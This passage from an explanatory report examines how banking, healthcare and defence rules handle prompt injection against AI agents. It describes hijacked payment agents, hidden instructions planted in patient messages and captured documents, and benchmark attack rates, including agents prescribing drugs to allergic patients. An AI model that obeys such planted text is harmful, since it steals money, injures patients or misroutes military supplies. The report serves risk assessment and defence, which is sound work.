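Under DORA, a bank that uses outside technology suppliers remains fully responsible for its own compliance. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and for critical functions it needs an exit plan and the right to inspect and audit the supplier. Inspection and audit rights could help a bank obtain the evidence behind a vendor's security claims. The survey of 100 agents found little of that evidence in public.

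European authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities therefore directly oversee Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic.

### Britain, Singapore and Dubai

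The UK has mostly applied its existing rules to AI. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, said it didn't plan extra regulation for AI. Its regime for senior managers already makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm, so a person can be held responsible even though an agent can't be disciplined. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach as "wait and see" and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. Anand and colleagues reported that by October the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

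Singapore has gone further towards AI-specific guidance. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that explicitly include AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. This last criterion is similar to the OCC's concept of transfer of agency. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

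*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and a Cambridge research initiative, is the most useful analysis of what it means to delegate to an agent. It does not set out the regulator's policy. It starts from the deployed system instead of the model, and considers what the system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect.

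The paper distinguishes an agent's capability and access from its intended authority, and raises the question of whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. The payment agent, for example, has permission to update a supplier's account number and to pay an invoice. When a fraudster hijacks the agent and it does both, a system that checks only permissions will approve the theft, because the bank allowed each action.

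To control the outcome, the bank has to check something else, such as whether the new account belongs to the supplier or whether the payment matches an order an employee placed. Human clerks can also make payments the bank doesn't want, but the bank can usually rely on them to recognise those payments, whereas an agent reading a hostile invoice may fail to.

The Dubai paper also states that recovery should go beyond restarting the service, so that a firm can trust its identities, data and transaction records again. A kill switch would stop the payment agent from sending more money, but it wouldn't show which of last month's account changes came from real suppliers. The bank would need a trustworthy record of the old account numbers, stored where the agent can't edit it.

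### Who pays for an unauthorised payment

Liability depends mainly on whose agent made the payment and whose money it was.

| Agent and money | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank's agent, the bank's money | The bank, which may have a contract claim against its supplier |
| The bank's agent, a consumer's money | The bank, because the consumer didn't authorise the payment |
| A business customer's agent, its own money | In the US often the business, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed |
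| A consumer's agent, the consumer's money | Unsettled |

The payment agent belongs in the top row, so the bank has a direct financial reason to secure it. The bank may not recover much through a contract claim, since software suppliers commonly cap their liability and can point out that they published the attack success rate.

The hardest case is a consumer who lets an outside agent use their account. US law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem quickly, and the bank has to show that a transfer was authorised. But under an exception that legislators wrote with cases like lending a card to a relative in mind, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave their card or login to the person who made it. The exception doesn't apply if the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's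 transfers.

If a customer gives an agent their login, the bank can argue that the customer has authorised whatever the agent does. The customer can reply that software isn't a person, and that a fraudster who hijacked the agent never had permission. Both arguments are reasonable, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect such cases to test the limits of consumer protection law.

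Evidence will also be a problem, because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). If a customer told the agent to spend at most $200 and it spent $900, the instruction may exist only in the agent company's records.

Large US banks responded in October 2026 by letting outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own, PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account and said its restriction would last until it had worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. Besides security, banks were concerned about their deposits, and had told regulators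 that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

In November several banks changed their terms too. Under Citi's new terms, everything an authorised outside agent does counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money.

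These terms may not determine who bears the loss, because US law doesn't let a contract waive a consumer's statutory protection against unauthorised transfers. A court would still have to decide whether a hijacked agent's payment was authorised. In December California began examining whether the terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

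EU law gives the customer stronger protection by default. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the right credentials doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented. The customer can still lose this protection through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a password qualifies. British banks must refund many victims of payment scams up to £85,000, but that rule is about fraudsters who deceive a customer and fits poorly when they deceive only the customer's software.

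### Whether agents need their own rules

The case for relying on existing rules is that a bank's duties mostly concern results. A stolen payment is the same loss whether a clerk, a program or an agent released it, and the bank is responsible in every case. Rules about particular technology also become outdated. If a 2025 rule had required banks to use the most resistant model then available, they would now have to use a much weaker model than they can buy. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of agents. She has also said that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

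Critics accept that the old model-risk guidance fitted agents badly but object that nothing replaced it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor agents, and banks won't know which answer is good enough. The OCC's November framework partly addresses this objection by showing banks which questions to expect, but it doesn't specify how strong their evidence has to be. One bank could test its payment agent with a fixed list of old attacks and another with skilled attackers who get 200 tries at each scenario, and both could truthfully tell an examiner that they had tested for prompt injection.

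The existing rules look adequate for deciding who is responsible when a bank's own agent loses money. They are weaker on what a bank must know before it deploys the agent, and a general duty to test "appropriately" doesn't fix that. A narrow requirement would help more than a separate AI rulebook. Regulators could ask banks to test any agent that moves money against adaptive attacks, state how many attempts the test allowed, repeat the test when the model changes, and report successful hijackings even when the losses are small. These reports would also begin to show how often banks' agents are attacked, which is the figure banks most lack.

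When a consumer's own agent makes a payment, better testing by the bank can't determine whether the customer authorised it. Legislators or courts will have to decide that. Until they do, banks' refusal to let outside agents move money limits losses crudely but effectively.

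## What healthcare rules require

A hospital agent that handles medication orders can disclose patient data to someone who shouldn't have it, or injure a patient by ordering the wrong drug or dose. In the US, these risks fall under separate rules, and complying with one set doesn't ensure compliance with the other. HIPAA mainly governs disclosure, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the risk of injury if the agent counts as a medical device.

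Such an agent would usually reach patient records through FHIR, the standard interface for exchanging health data. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on doctors' work, gave its agents realistic permissions. They could read notes, test results and existing prescriptions, and could create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. In a real hospital, some text in a record comes from outside, such as referral letters and patients' messages. An attacker can therefore plant instructions for the agent in that text, and could get data out through the messages the agent sends.

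### Patient data under HIPAA

The HIPAA Security Rule covers healthcare providers, insurers and the suppliers that handle electronic patient data for them. They must accurately and thoroughly analyse the risks to the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability, then reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level". The rule sets no numerical threshold for this level, but organisations must consider their size and capabilities, their technical infrastructure, the cost of security measures, and how likely and serious the risks are.

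The rule also requires access controls, including a unique identity for each user, and audit controls that record activity for review. If an agent opens 4,000 records overnight under a doctor's login, the log will show that the doctor opened them. Giving the agent its own identity fixes that, but investigators will also need to know what the agent read just before it opened the records. The hospital therefore has to keep the text that went into the model and protect this new store of patient data.

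If a hijacked agent sends records to a stranger, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the records belong to 600 patients in one state, it must also notify the federal health department (HHS) and local media within that time. The 60 days start when the hospital learns of the breach or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence, so failing to read the logs doesn't extend the deadline.

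### A known weakness in the risk analysis

Developers publish attack success rates, and the UK's cybersecurity agency has warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. A hospital therefore can't treat it as an unforeseeable weakness. It has to be in the risk analysis, along with the measures that reduce the risk. An entry for the medication-order agent might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Medication-order agent |
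|---|---|
| Weakness | The model may follow instructions in letters, notes and patient messages |
| Evidence | The developer's rate, with its attempt budget and date, and the hospital's own tests |
| Likelihood | Attack frequency unknown, but anyone with a portal account can send text |
| Impact | Disclosure of every record the agent can open |
| Measures | Access to one patient at a time, no messages to outside addresses |
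| What remains | Possible disclosure of that patient's data |

HIPAA does not automatically forbid an agent with a 30% residual rate. The rate could be tolerable if the agent can open only the record of the patient who wrote the message and reply only to that patient. The same rate would be very hard to defend for an agent that reads incoming letters, searches all patients and sends email.

Ignoring the rate could also make a penalty larger, because HIPAA penalties rise with culpability, from violations the organisation couldn't reasonably have known about up to wilful neglect. Enforcement isn't limited to hospitals. In June, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer, after a ransomware investigation.

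In January 2025 HHS proposed much more specific security duties, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, a technology inventory, penetration tests at least once a year, and procedures to restore certain systems within 72 hours. These duties are not in force. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists the proposal as a "long-term action", after projecting a final rule for May 2026. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule still applies.

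HHS may still change or drop the proposal. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), more than 100 healthcare organisations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw it, while the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare has increased pressure to modernise the rule. The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that parts of the proposal refer to "prevailing" standards without naming any. In December 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed a separate HIPAA rule on privacy and coordinated care, which does not cover these security duties.

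Annual penetration tests would help secure agents, but a hospital could pass one without anyone trying a prompt injection. The existing duty to analyse risk covers prompt injection, if the hospital takes that duty seriously.

### When an agent becomes a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. Scheduling and billing software is generally outside the definition. Some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is also outside it, provided the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

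An agent that drafts an order and explains its reasons might qualify for this exemption. One that places orders itself would have a much harder time qualifying, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. Prompt injection also weakens the rationale for the exemption. If an attacker has planted a false guideline in the record, the doctor may review the agent's reasons carefully and still approve the wrong drug.

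For internet-connected devices with software that could be vulnerable to attack, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds cybersecurity duties. When the maker applies to sell the device, it must provide:

- a plan to monitor and fix vulnerabilities after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and that deliver regular updates and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities
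- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components

The FDA's guidance on premarket cybersecurity, which it substantially revised in June 2025, recommends threat modelling, a security risk assessment and penetration testing. The guidance sets no maximum attack success rate. But section 524B is based on the assumption that makers can patch serious vulnerabilities, and no patch closes prompt injection completely, so the maker of a medication-order agent would have to show that something outside the model, such as a fixed dose limit, controls the remaining risk.

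The maker can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, including model upgrades, but the plan has to describe those changes and how the maker will test them. It would be hard to write such a plan for a hosted model that its developer replaces without notice. If a hospital connects a general model to its own record system, it is also less clear who counts as the maker, and the security work may fall to the hospital.

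In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions is usually a device that needs assessment by an outside body. The device regulation requires makers to take information security into account. The AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds duties, including resilience against attempts to manipulate the system. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028. A maker can reasonably plan around the later date for the AI Act duties, but the device regulation's security requirement already applies.

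### Severity, probability and attackers

Device makers commonly manage safety risks with ISO 14971, an international standard. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers often split the probability into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

Here *P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as a wrong order reaching a nurse, and *P*₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. The maker decides in advance which combinations of probability and severity are acceptable. If a risk is too high, the maker should first try to remove the hazard through design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last.

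For an agent, *P*₁ depends on how often somebody attacks it. Suppose 2% of hostile messages produce a wrong order, pharmacists and nurses miss 10% of those orders, and 25% of the missed orders cause serious injury. There would then be one serious injury per 2,000 hostile messages. These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate each percentage from tests or incident records.

| Hostile messages a year | Expected serious injuries |
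|---|---|
| 6 | one in about 330 years |
| 60 | one in about 33 years |
| 6,000 | three a year |

The first row might look acceptable to a device maker, but the last is a disaster. As with the payment agent, past attack figures are a poor guide, because successful attacks attract more of them. The 10% isn't fixed either, since an attacker can choose errors that pharmacists are likely to miss.

ISO's companion guidance says that the probability of some events, including sabotage, cannot be estimated, and suggests evaluating them by the nature of the harm. The FDA's guidance similarly directs makers to assess how exploitable a weakness is instead of predicting attacks from historical data. Judging by severity alone would rule out almost any agent involved in prescribing, because it could cause a death. A better approach is to assume that an attack will happen and examine what would stop it.

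### Experiments on medical models

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per model with an attack and three times without. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions cited invented studies or guidelines to make a dangerous drug look safe.

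The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the recommendation remained two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. The team then tested its most dangerous scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman, on larger models. The attack worked in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only five runs per model, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%.

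This is good evidence that fluent medical advice can be dangerously wrong, but we can infer little from it about a hospital agent. The models had no tools or patient records. The larger-model test simulated an attack in which malicious code in the browser changed the patient's message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could often change the answer on the patient's screen directly.

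*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came much closer. Its simulated hospital has 22 tools for working with patients, diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and billing. A legitimate user asks for something like a diagnosis, while an attacker manipulates the tools or the information they return. The table shows attack success rates for four of the eight malicious goals, with each model running in its developer's own agent software.

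| Model | Prescribe despite an allergy | Order a needless expensive test | Give a false diagnosis | Misuse patient data | All eight goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0% | 84.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 61.5% | 75.0% | 16.7% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 26.9% | 71.4% | 56.7% | 51.7% |

Opus 4.6 never disclosed unnecessary patient data, but it prescribed drugs to allergic patients in 60% of cases. A hospital that tested only for privacy would have judged this agent safe, and the overall rate of 16.6% would also have greatly understated the allergy problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training covers privacy well but does a poor job of covering allergies.

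Opus 4.6 prescribed the drug in 66.7% of cases when the user openly told it to, so the allergy result isn't mainly about hidden instructions. An ordinary program that checks every order against the allergy list would fix this, but better injection defences wouldn't. Opus 4.6 also completed only 60.3% of treatment-planning tasks when nobody attacked it, so a hospital would have had reason to reject it before considering security.

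Newer models and training methods do much better on the same benchmark. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to resist injections. An earlier method trained the model to prefer safe answers but also kept it close to its original, vulnerable behaviour. SecPO instead keeps it close to the original model's answers to the same input without the injection. It also trains on stronger attacks, which an automated attacker refined over up to 240 tries.

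Across 1,838 DTap cases, the attack success rate fell from 50.8% for the original model to 7.6% for the SecPO model. The rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 2.2% for Claude Opus 5. In one medical case, the attacker asked for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The SecPO model correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids, while a model trained with the earlier method reported a different bowel condition. In another, the earlier model, but not the SecPO model, ordered a needless MRI. The 7.6% pools medical cases with finance, law and other fields, so it isn't a rate for hospitals. The attacks were also fixed in advance, not adapted to the SecPO model.

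| Study | Where the attacker's text was | Patient records and tools | Resemblance to a hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | The patient's own message | Neither | Low |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Tool descriptions, tool results and other context | Both, simulated | Moderate |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues | Tool descriptions, in the medical examples | Both, simulated | Moderate |

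An attacker would probably have to compromise a supplier or an administrator to change a tool's description in a real hospital. Sending a false referral letter is much easier, but it might work less often, since Chen, Liu and colleagues found that, across all fields, injections in tools succeeded more often than those in the surrounding content. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) used more realistic entry points for a hospital, placing attacks in free-text fields about patient visits and in the data attached to X-ray records, with 20 scenarios for each.

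### Instructions that belong in a record

Chen, Peng and colleagues assume that the agent can tell which text is trusted, and train it to ignore instructions in all other text. This works for a shopping agent reading product reviews, but a cardiologist's letter may legitimately contain an instruction such as "double the dose from Monday", which a doctor may ask the agent to carry out. The patient could be harmed if the agent ignores a genuine letter or obeys a forged one. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that reliably following only instructions consistent with the user's request is an open problem.

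*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for systems in which several models work together on a patient's record. One step separates clinical judgements from the rest of the record, a second flags suspicious records, and a third checks the judgements against the remaining evidence. The success rates of the three steps imply that the defence caught about 81% of the records where an injection had fooled the system. It changed only 0.2% of correct answers on clean records. A cruder defence, deleting every judgement from flagged records, cut accuracy from 52% to 40% on one test when the note was true.

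An attack success rate also leaves out how badly a patient might be hurt. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, score medical answers from 0 to 4 for severity and report a Clinical Harm Event Rate alongside the attack success rate:

$$\text{CHER}_3 = \frac{\text{attacked cases with severity 3 or 4}}{\text{all attacked cases}}$$

The attack success rate counts every result scored at severity 2 or above. Across 13 models, lowering this rate didn't always lower the rate of severe harm, so a defence can stop many minor errors and still miss the severe ones. The exact figures matter less than the method, because the models were older and had no tools, and another language model assigned the severity scores. A hospital could apply the method to its own agent by counting wrong insulin doses separately from wrong paracetamol doses.

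There has been little testing of medication orders. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a benchmark of 300 doctor-written tasks, but only three require a medication order, so the paper adds 15 tasks on replacing potassium and magnesium. The test server acknowledges orders without saving them, so the experiment can't show whether a pharmacist or nurse would have stopped a bad one.

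### What the medication-order agent could do alone

These limits are a reasonable starting point for the hospital, not a legal standard:

| Action | Likely harm from a hijacking | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current patient's medicines, allergies and test results | A misleading summary | Unattended |
| Draft an order | A wrong draft | Unattended, but a clinician must sign |
| Request a routine blood test | A needless test | Unattended, with a daily cap |
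| Start or stop a drug, or change its dose | Serious injury | A clinician decides |
| Order insulin, opioids, blood thinners or intravenous potassium | Possibly death | A clinician decides and a pharmacist checks |
| Search other patients' records | Mass disclosure | No permission |
| Edit the allergy list or override an allergy warning | Loss of the check that would catch a wrong order | No permission |

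The last row needs particular care because an agent that can remove a penicillin allergy from the record can prevent the pharmacy's software from flagging a penicillin order.

Stopping a drug should be classed as a dangerous action, even though it may look cautious. A patient who misses a blood thinner can have a stroke, whereas a payment agent can usually hold a suspicious transfer for a day without hurting anyone.

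Renewing a prescription at the same dose is the best candidate for more autonomy. An ordinary program could confirm that a clinician recently signed the same order, that the patient's kidney tests are up to date and that no new allergy or drug interaction applies. A hijacked agent could then at most renew something a clinician had already approved. State law may still require a licensed prescriber to authorise the renewal, and the program would miss a pregnancy nobody had recorded.

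For everything else, the clinician should check the order against the original test results and letters, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false reason. The hospital phishing study suggests that approval can fail, so the pharmacist should not rely on the agent's explanation either.

### If the agent is shut off during care

Suppose the agent drafts potassium orders for several wards, and the security team shuts it off at 2 a.m. Some orders have already gone to the pharmacy, others are waiting for a signature, and a dozen low potassium results have no draft order. If staff don't know where each patient's order stands, one patient may get no potassium while another gets it twice, and too much potassium can stop the heart.

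The hospital therefore needs a list of unfinished work that staff can open without the agent. Someone on duty has to be responsible for that list, and clinicians need to be able to write the orders themselves. HIPAA already requires a contingency plan and a way to reach patient data in an emergency, but those rules mainly cover data. Even the proposed 72-hour limit for restoring systems would be far too long for a patient who needs potassium the same night.

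If every obvious prompt injection automatically shuts the agent off, an attacker can disrupt the wards by sending crude instructions that the model would never have followed. It would be safer to isolate the suspicious message and withdraw the agent's permission to submit orders, while leaving clinicians with the original records. Staff should ignore the agent's summaries until someone has checked what it read.

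Hospitals can rehearse a shutdown before giving the agent any real authority. They can switch it off on an ordinary weekday, with extra staff ready, and measure how long it takes until every waiting test result has either an order or a clinician's decision not to treat.

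## What defence organisations require

A US military system needs an authorisation to operate (ATO) before it goes into use, meaning that a named official has accepted its residual risk. Banks and hospitals, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves when an agent is ready, and answer to examiners or investigators afterwards. An ATO covers a particular system in a particular setting. If one command has approved a model for drafting reports, another command needs its own decision before it lets the same model reroute fuel, though it can reuse some of the evidence.

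### How authorisation works

The steps come from the Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote for federal agencies and the Pentagon adapted. A logistics agent that reads supply requests and delivery records and reroutes fuel would go through them roughly like this:

1. **Categorise.** The system's owner rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Integrity would probably be high, because a false route could leave a unit without fuel.
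2. **Select and implement controls.** The team chooses safeguards from NIST's catalogue to match those ratings, such as access limits and logging, and documents how the system applies each one. NIST is also drafting control sets for AI agents.
3. **Assess.** An assessor who didn't build the system checks whether the controls work.
4. **Authorise.** The official reads the assessment and the list of unfixed weaknesses, then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. The official can also permit a limited period of testing on the live network.
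5. **Monitor.** The team watches for new weaknesses, and a significant change to the system goes back to the official.

The U.S. Army's *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025) allows a team that can't carry out the required software assessment to ask for an exception, stating the cost and the effect on the mission. The Army then judges the request by the risk to that system and to the wider Army. A team with nobody able to run prompt injection tests might well ask for an exception on similar grounds.

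A first authorisation takes six months to three years, and the delay sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system, according to a working group's report cited by FedTech (2025).

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its old framework, which it criticised for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The new construct relies much more on automation and continuous monitoring. It has five phases, which ExecutiveGov lists as design, build, test, onboard and operations.

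The official still makes the decision, and the change seems incomplete. Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) describes the old framework as replaced, but Carroll's *Outpaced* (2026) still treated it as the framework governing federal authorisations in August 2026. The Army also offers continuous authorisation. To qualify, a system needs an existing ATO, a certified process for building and releasing software, and constant security monitoring, according to *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (U.S. Army, 2024).

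The latest change is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that military organisations must set risk requirements for each AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and monitor those benchmarks during use. They must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software. The AI rules mostly concern software development, and each organisation decides what counts as sufficient.

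### What an attack success rate adds to the decision

None of these rules sets a maximum attack success rate (ASR). In the assessment, a measured rate would help the official estimate how likely a hijacking is.

If an enemy plants hostile text in 50 delivery records during a campaign, and the attempts are independent, at least one success is practically certain when 30% of such attempts succeed. The chance is 64% at a 2% success rate and about 5% at 0.1%. The official still has to find out what one success could do. A hijacking may only waste a movement officer's time if that officer checks every new route against the original requests, but a unit could run out of fuel if the agent dispatches the trucks itself.

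Test conditions matter more in defence than in banking because the likely attacker is more skilled. Claude Fable 5.1 did very well against a fixed pool of attacks, but an automated attacker succeeded in most of its coding scenarios. An official who saw only the first result would badly underestimate what a foreign intelligence service could do. The assessment should state the model version, the agent's permissions, which defences were on, and how long skilled people spent attacking it.

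The rate also goes out of date, because authorisations commonly last up to three years while developers release new models every few months. A new model should count as a significant change that requires retesting the agent, even if the rest of the software stays the same.

### What sets defence apart

A foreign intelligence service may want access to one particular network and can spend a year trying to get it, whereas a fraudster usually wants a return on his time and will move on to an easier bank. The service can rent or download the model that the logistics agent uses, build a rough copy of the agent, and practise until an attack works reliably. The agent's performance in its weakest scenario therefore matters much more than its average performance.

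Expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size, is also harder to use for secrets than for payments. It works tolerably across thousands of payments, and a bank can ask another bank to return one. It doesn't work for a single disclosure that could get someone killed and end an operation that took ten years to build, because nobody can take back an informant's name once a foreign service has read it.

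Refusing a useful tool can also lead to deaths. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) gives reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of missions that AI can make safer for people. If the logistics agent would get blood to a field hospital two hours sooner, an official who refuses to use it because of its 2% attack success rate is accepting a risk to the wounded instead.

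This argument is strong for some agents but weak for most. It requires someone to have measured both the two hours and the 2%. An agent that summarises meetings on a classified network saves staff time, but that is a weak reason to put the contents of those meetings at risk.

### Whether an isolated network removes the threat

Classified military networks have no direct connection to the public internet, so it's tempting to conclude that prompt injection can't reach an agent there.

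Isolation helps because a stranger can't email the agent, and a hijacked agent can't send files to a web address, which is the usual way to steal data. Attackers also see little of what happens after an attempt, so they have a harder time improving the next one.

But these networks exist to process information from outside, and an adversary may have written some of it:

| What the agent reads | Who could plant text in it |
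|---|---|
| Captured documents and intercepted messages | The adversary, who may expect someone to collect them |
| Parts catalogues and delivery records | Anyone who compromises a supplier |
| Foreign news and social media copied onto the network | Almost anyone |
| Logs of attempted intrusions | The intruder, through file names or web requests |

Staff and automated filters check files before they enter a classified network, typically for malware, unusual formats or the wrong classification markings. Such filters have very little to detect in a plain sentence saying that a depot has closed and fuel should go elsewhere. Isolation has also failed against ordinary malware, as in 2008, when malicious code on a flash drive spread to classified US military networks.

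The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA and its allied partners released in May, warns that external data sources can carry indirect injections. In one of its hypothetical cases, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. A military supply agent on an isolated network could have the same weakness if the compromised tool came from a trusted supplier.

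A hijacked agent can do many kinds of harm without a connection out of the network. It could send fuel to the wrong depot or leave a warning out of a commander's summary. The attacker may even be able to see the result from outside, because satellite images can show whether a convoy turned round.

Isolation can also slow defenders. Each new model has to be transferred and approved before it reaches the classified network, so the agent there may run on an older, weaker model. Test results stay valid for longer when the model doesn't change, but an attack that works on it also keeps working.

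An official can reasonably assume that isolation reduces the number of attackers and the risk of a leak, but isolated agents still need prompt injection tests. The tests should put hostile text where an enemy could put it, such as in a captured document, because results from a spoofed marketing email may not carry over.

### US law on military AI security

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two main provisions on AI security. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover threats including "adversarial prompt injection", jailbreaks, data leaks, model tampering and supply chain attacks. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but Congress left the Pentagon to decide how strict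 they should be.

The same section required a review of the Pentagon's existing practices and a report by 31 August on security gaps and the use of unauthorised and foreign AI software. Congress was still waiting for the report three weeks before the deadline, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The report goes to the armed services committees, and the section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it.

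The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls this an important first.

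Section 1513 bases the level of protection on the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the AI. It doesn't mention prompt injection, so a contractor could fully protect a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and still deliver an agent that follows instructions in a captured letter. Section 1512 is more relevant to hijacking, but it binds the Pentagon and not its suppliers. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update on the framework, but not for the framework itself.

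Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. In July 2026 the Pentagon halted CMMC's second phase, keeping contractors' self-assessments but dropping the planned requirement for third-party certification (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The second phase had been due on 10 November (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*). Until the Pentagon settles this, a rule for AI contractors that relied on CMMC would depend largely on their self-assessments.

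The act also calls for a department-wide framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Vincent reported in October 2026, in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, that the bill would add reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

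*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's main route for buying software and found that AI controls often exist in principle but are missing from the guidance that programme staff follow. For now, staff who don't know to ask for a control are likely to get whatever approach the contractor prefers. The buyer of the logistics agent should therefore write adaptive prompt injection tests into the contract.

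### Allied guidance

The May guidance is much stricter than US law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. If read literally, the advice rules out the logistics agent and nearly any agent on a classified network. The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies acknowledge in it that agents increasingly operate in defence.

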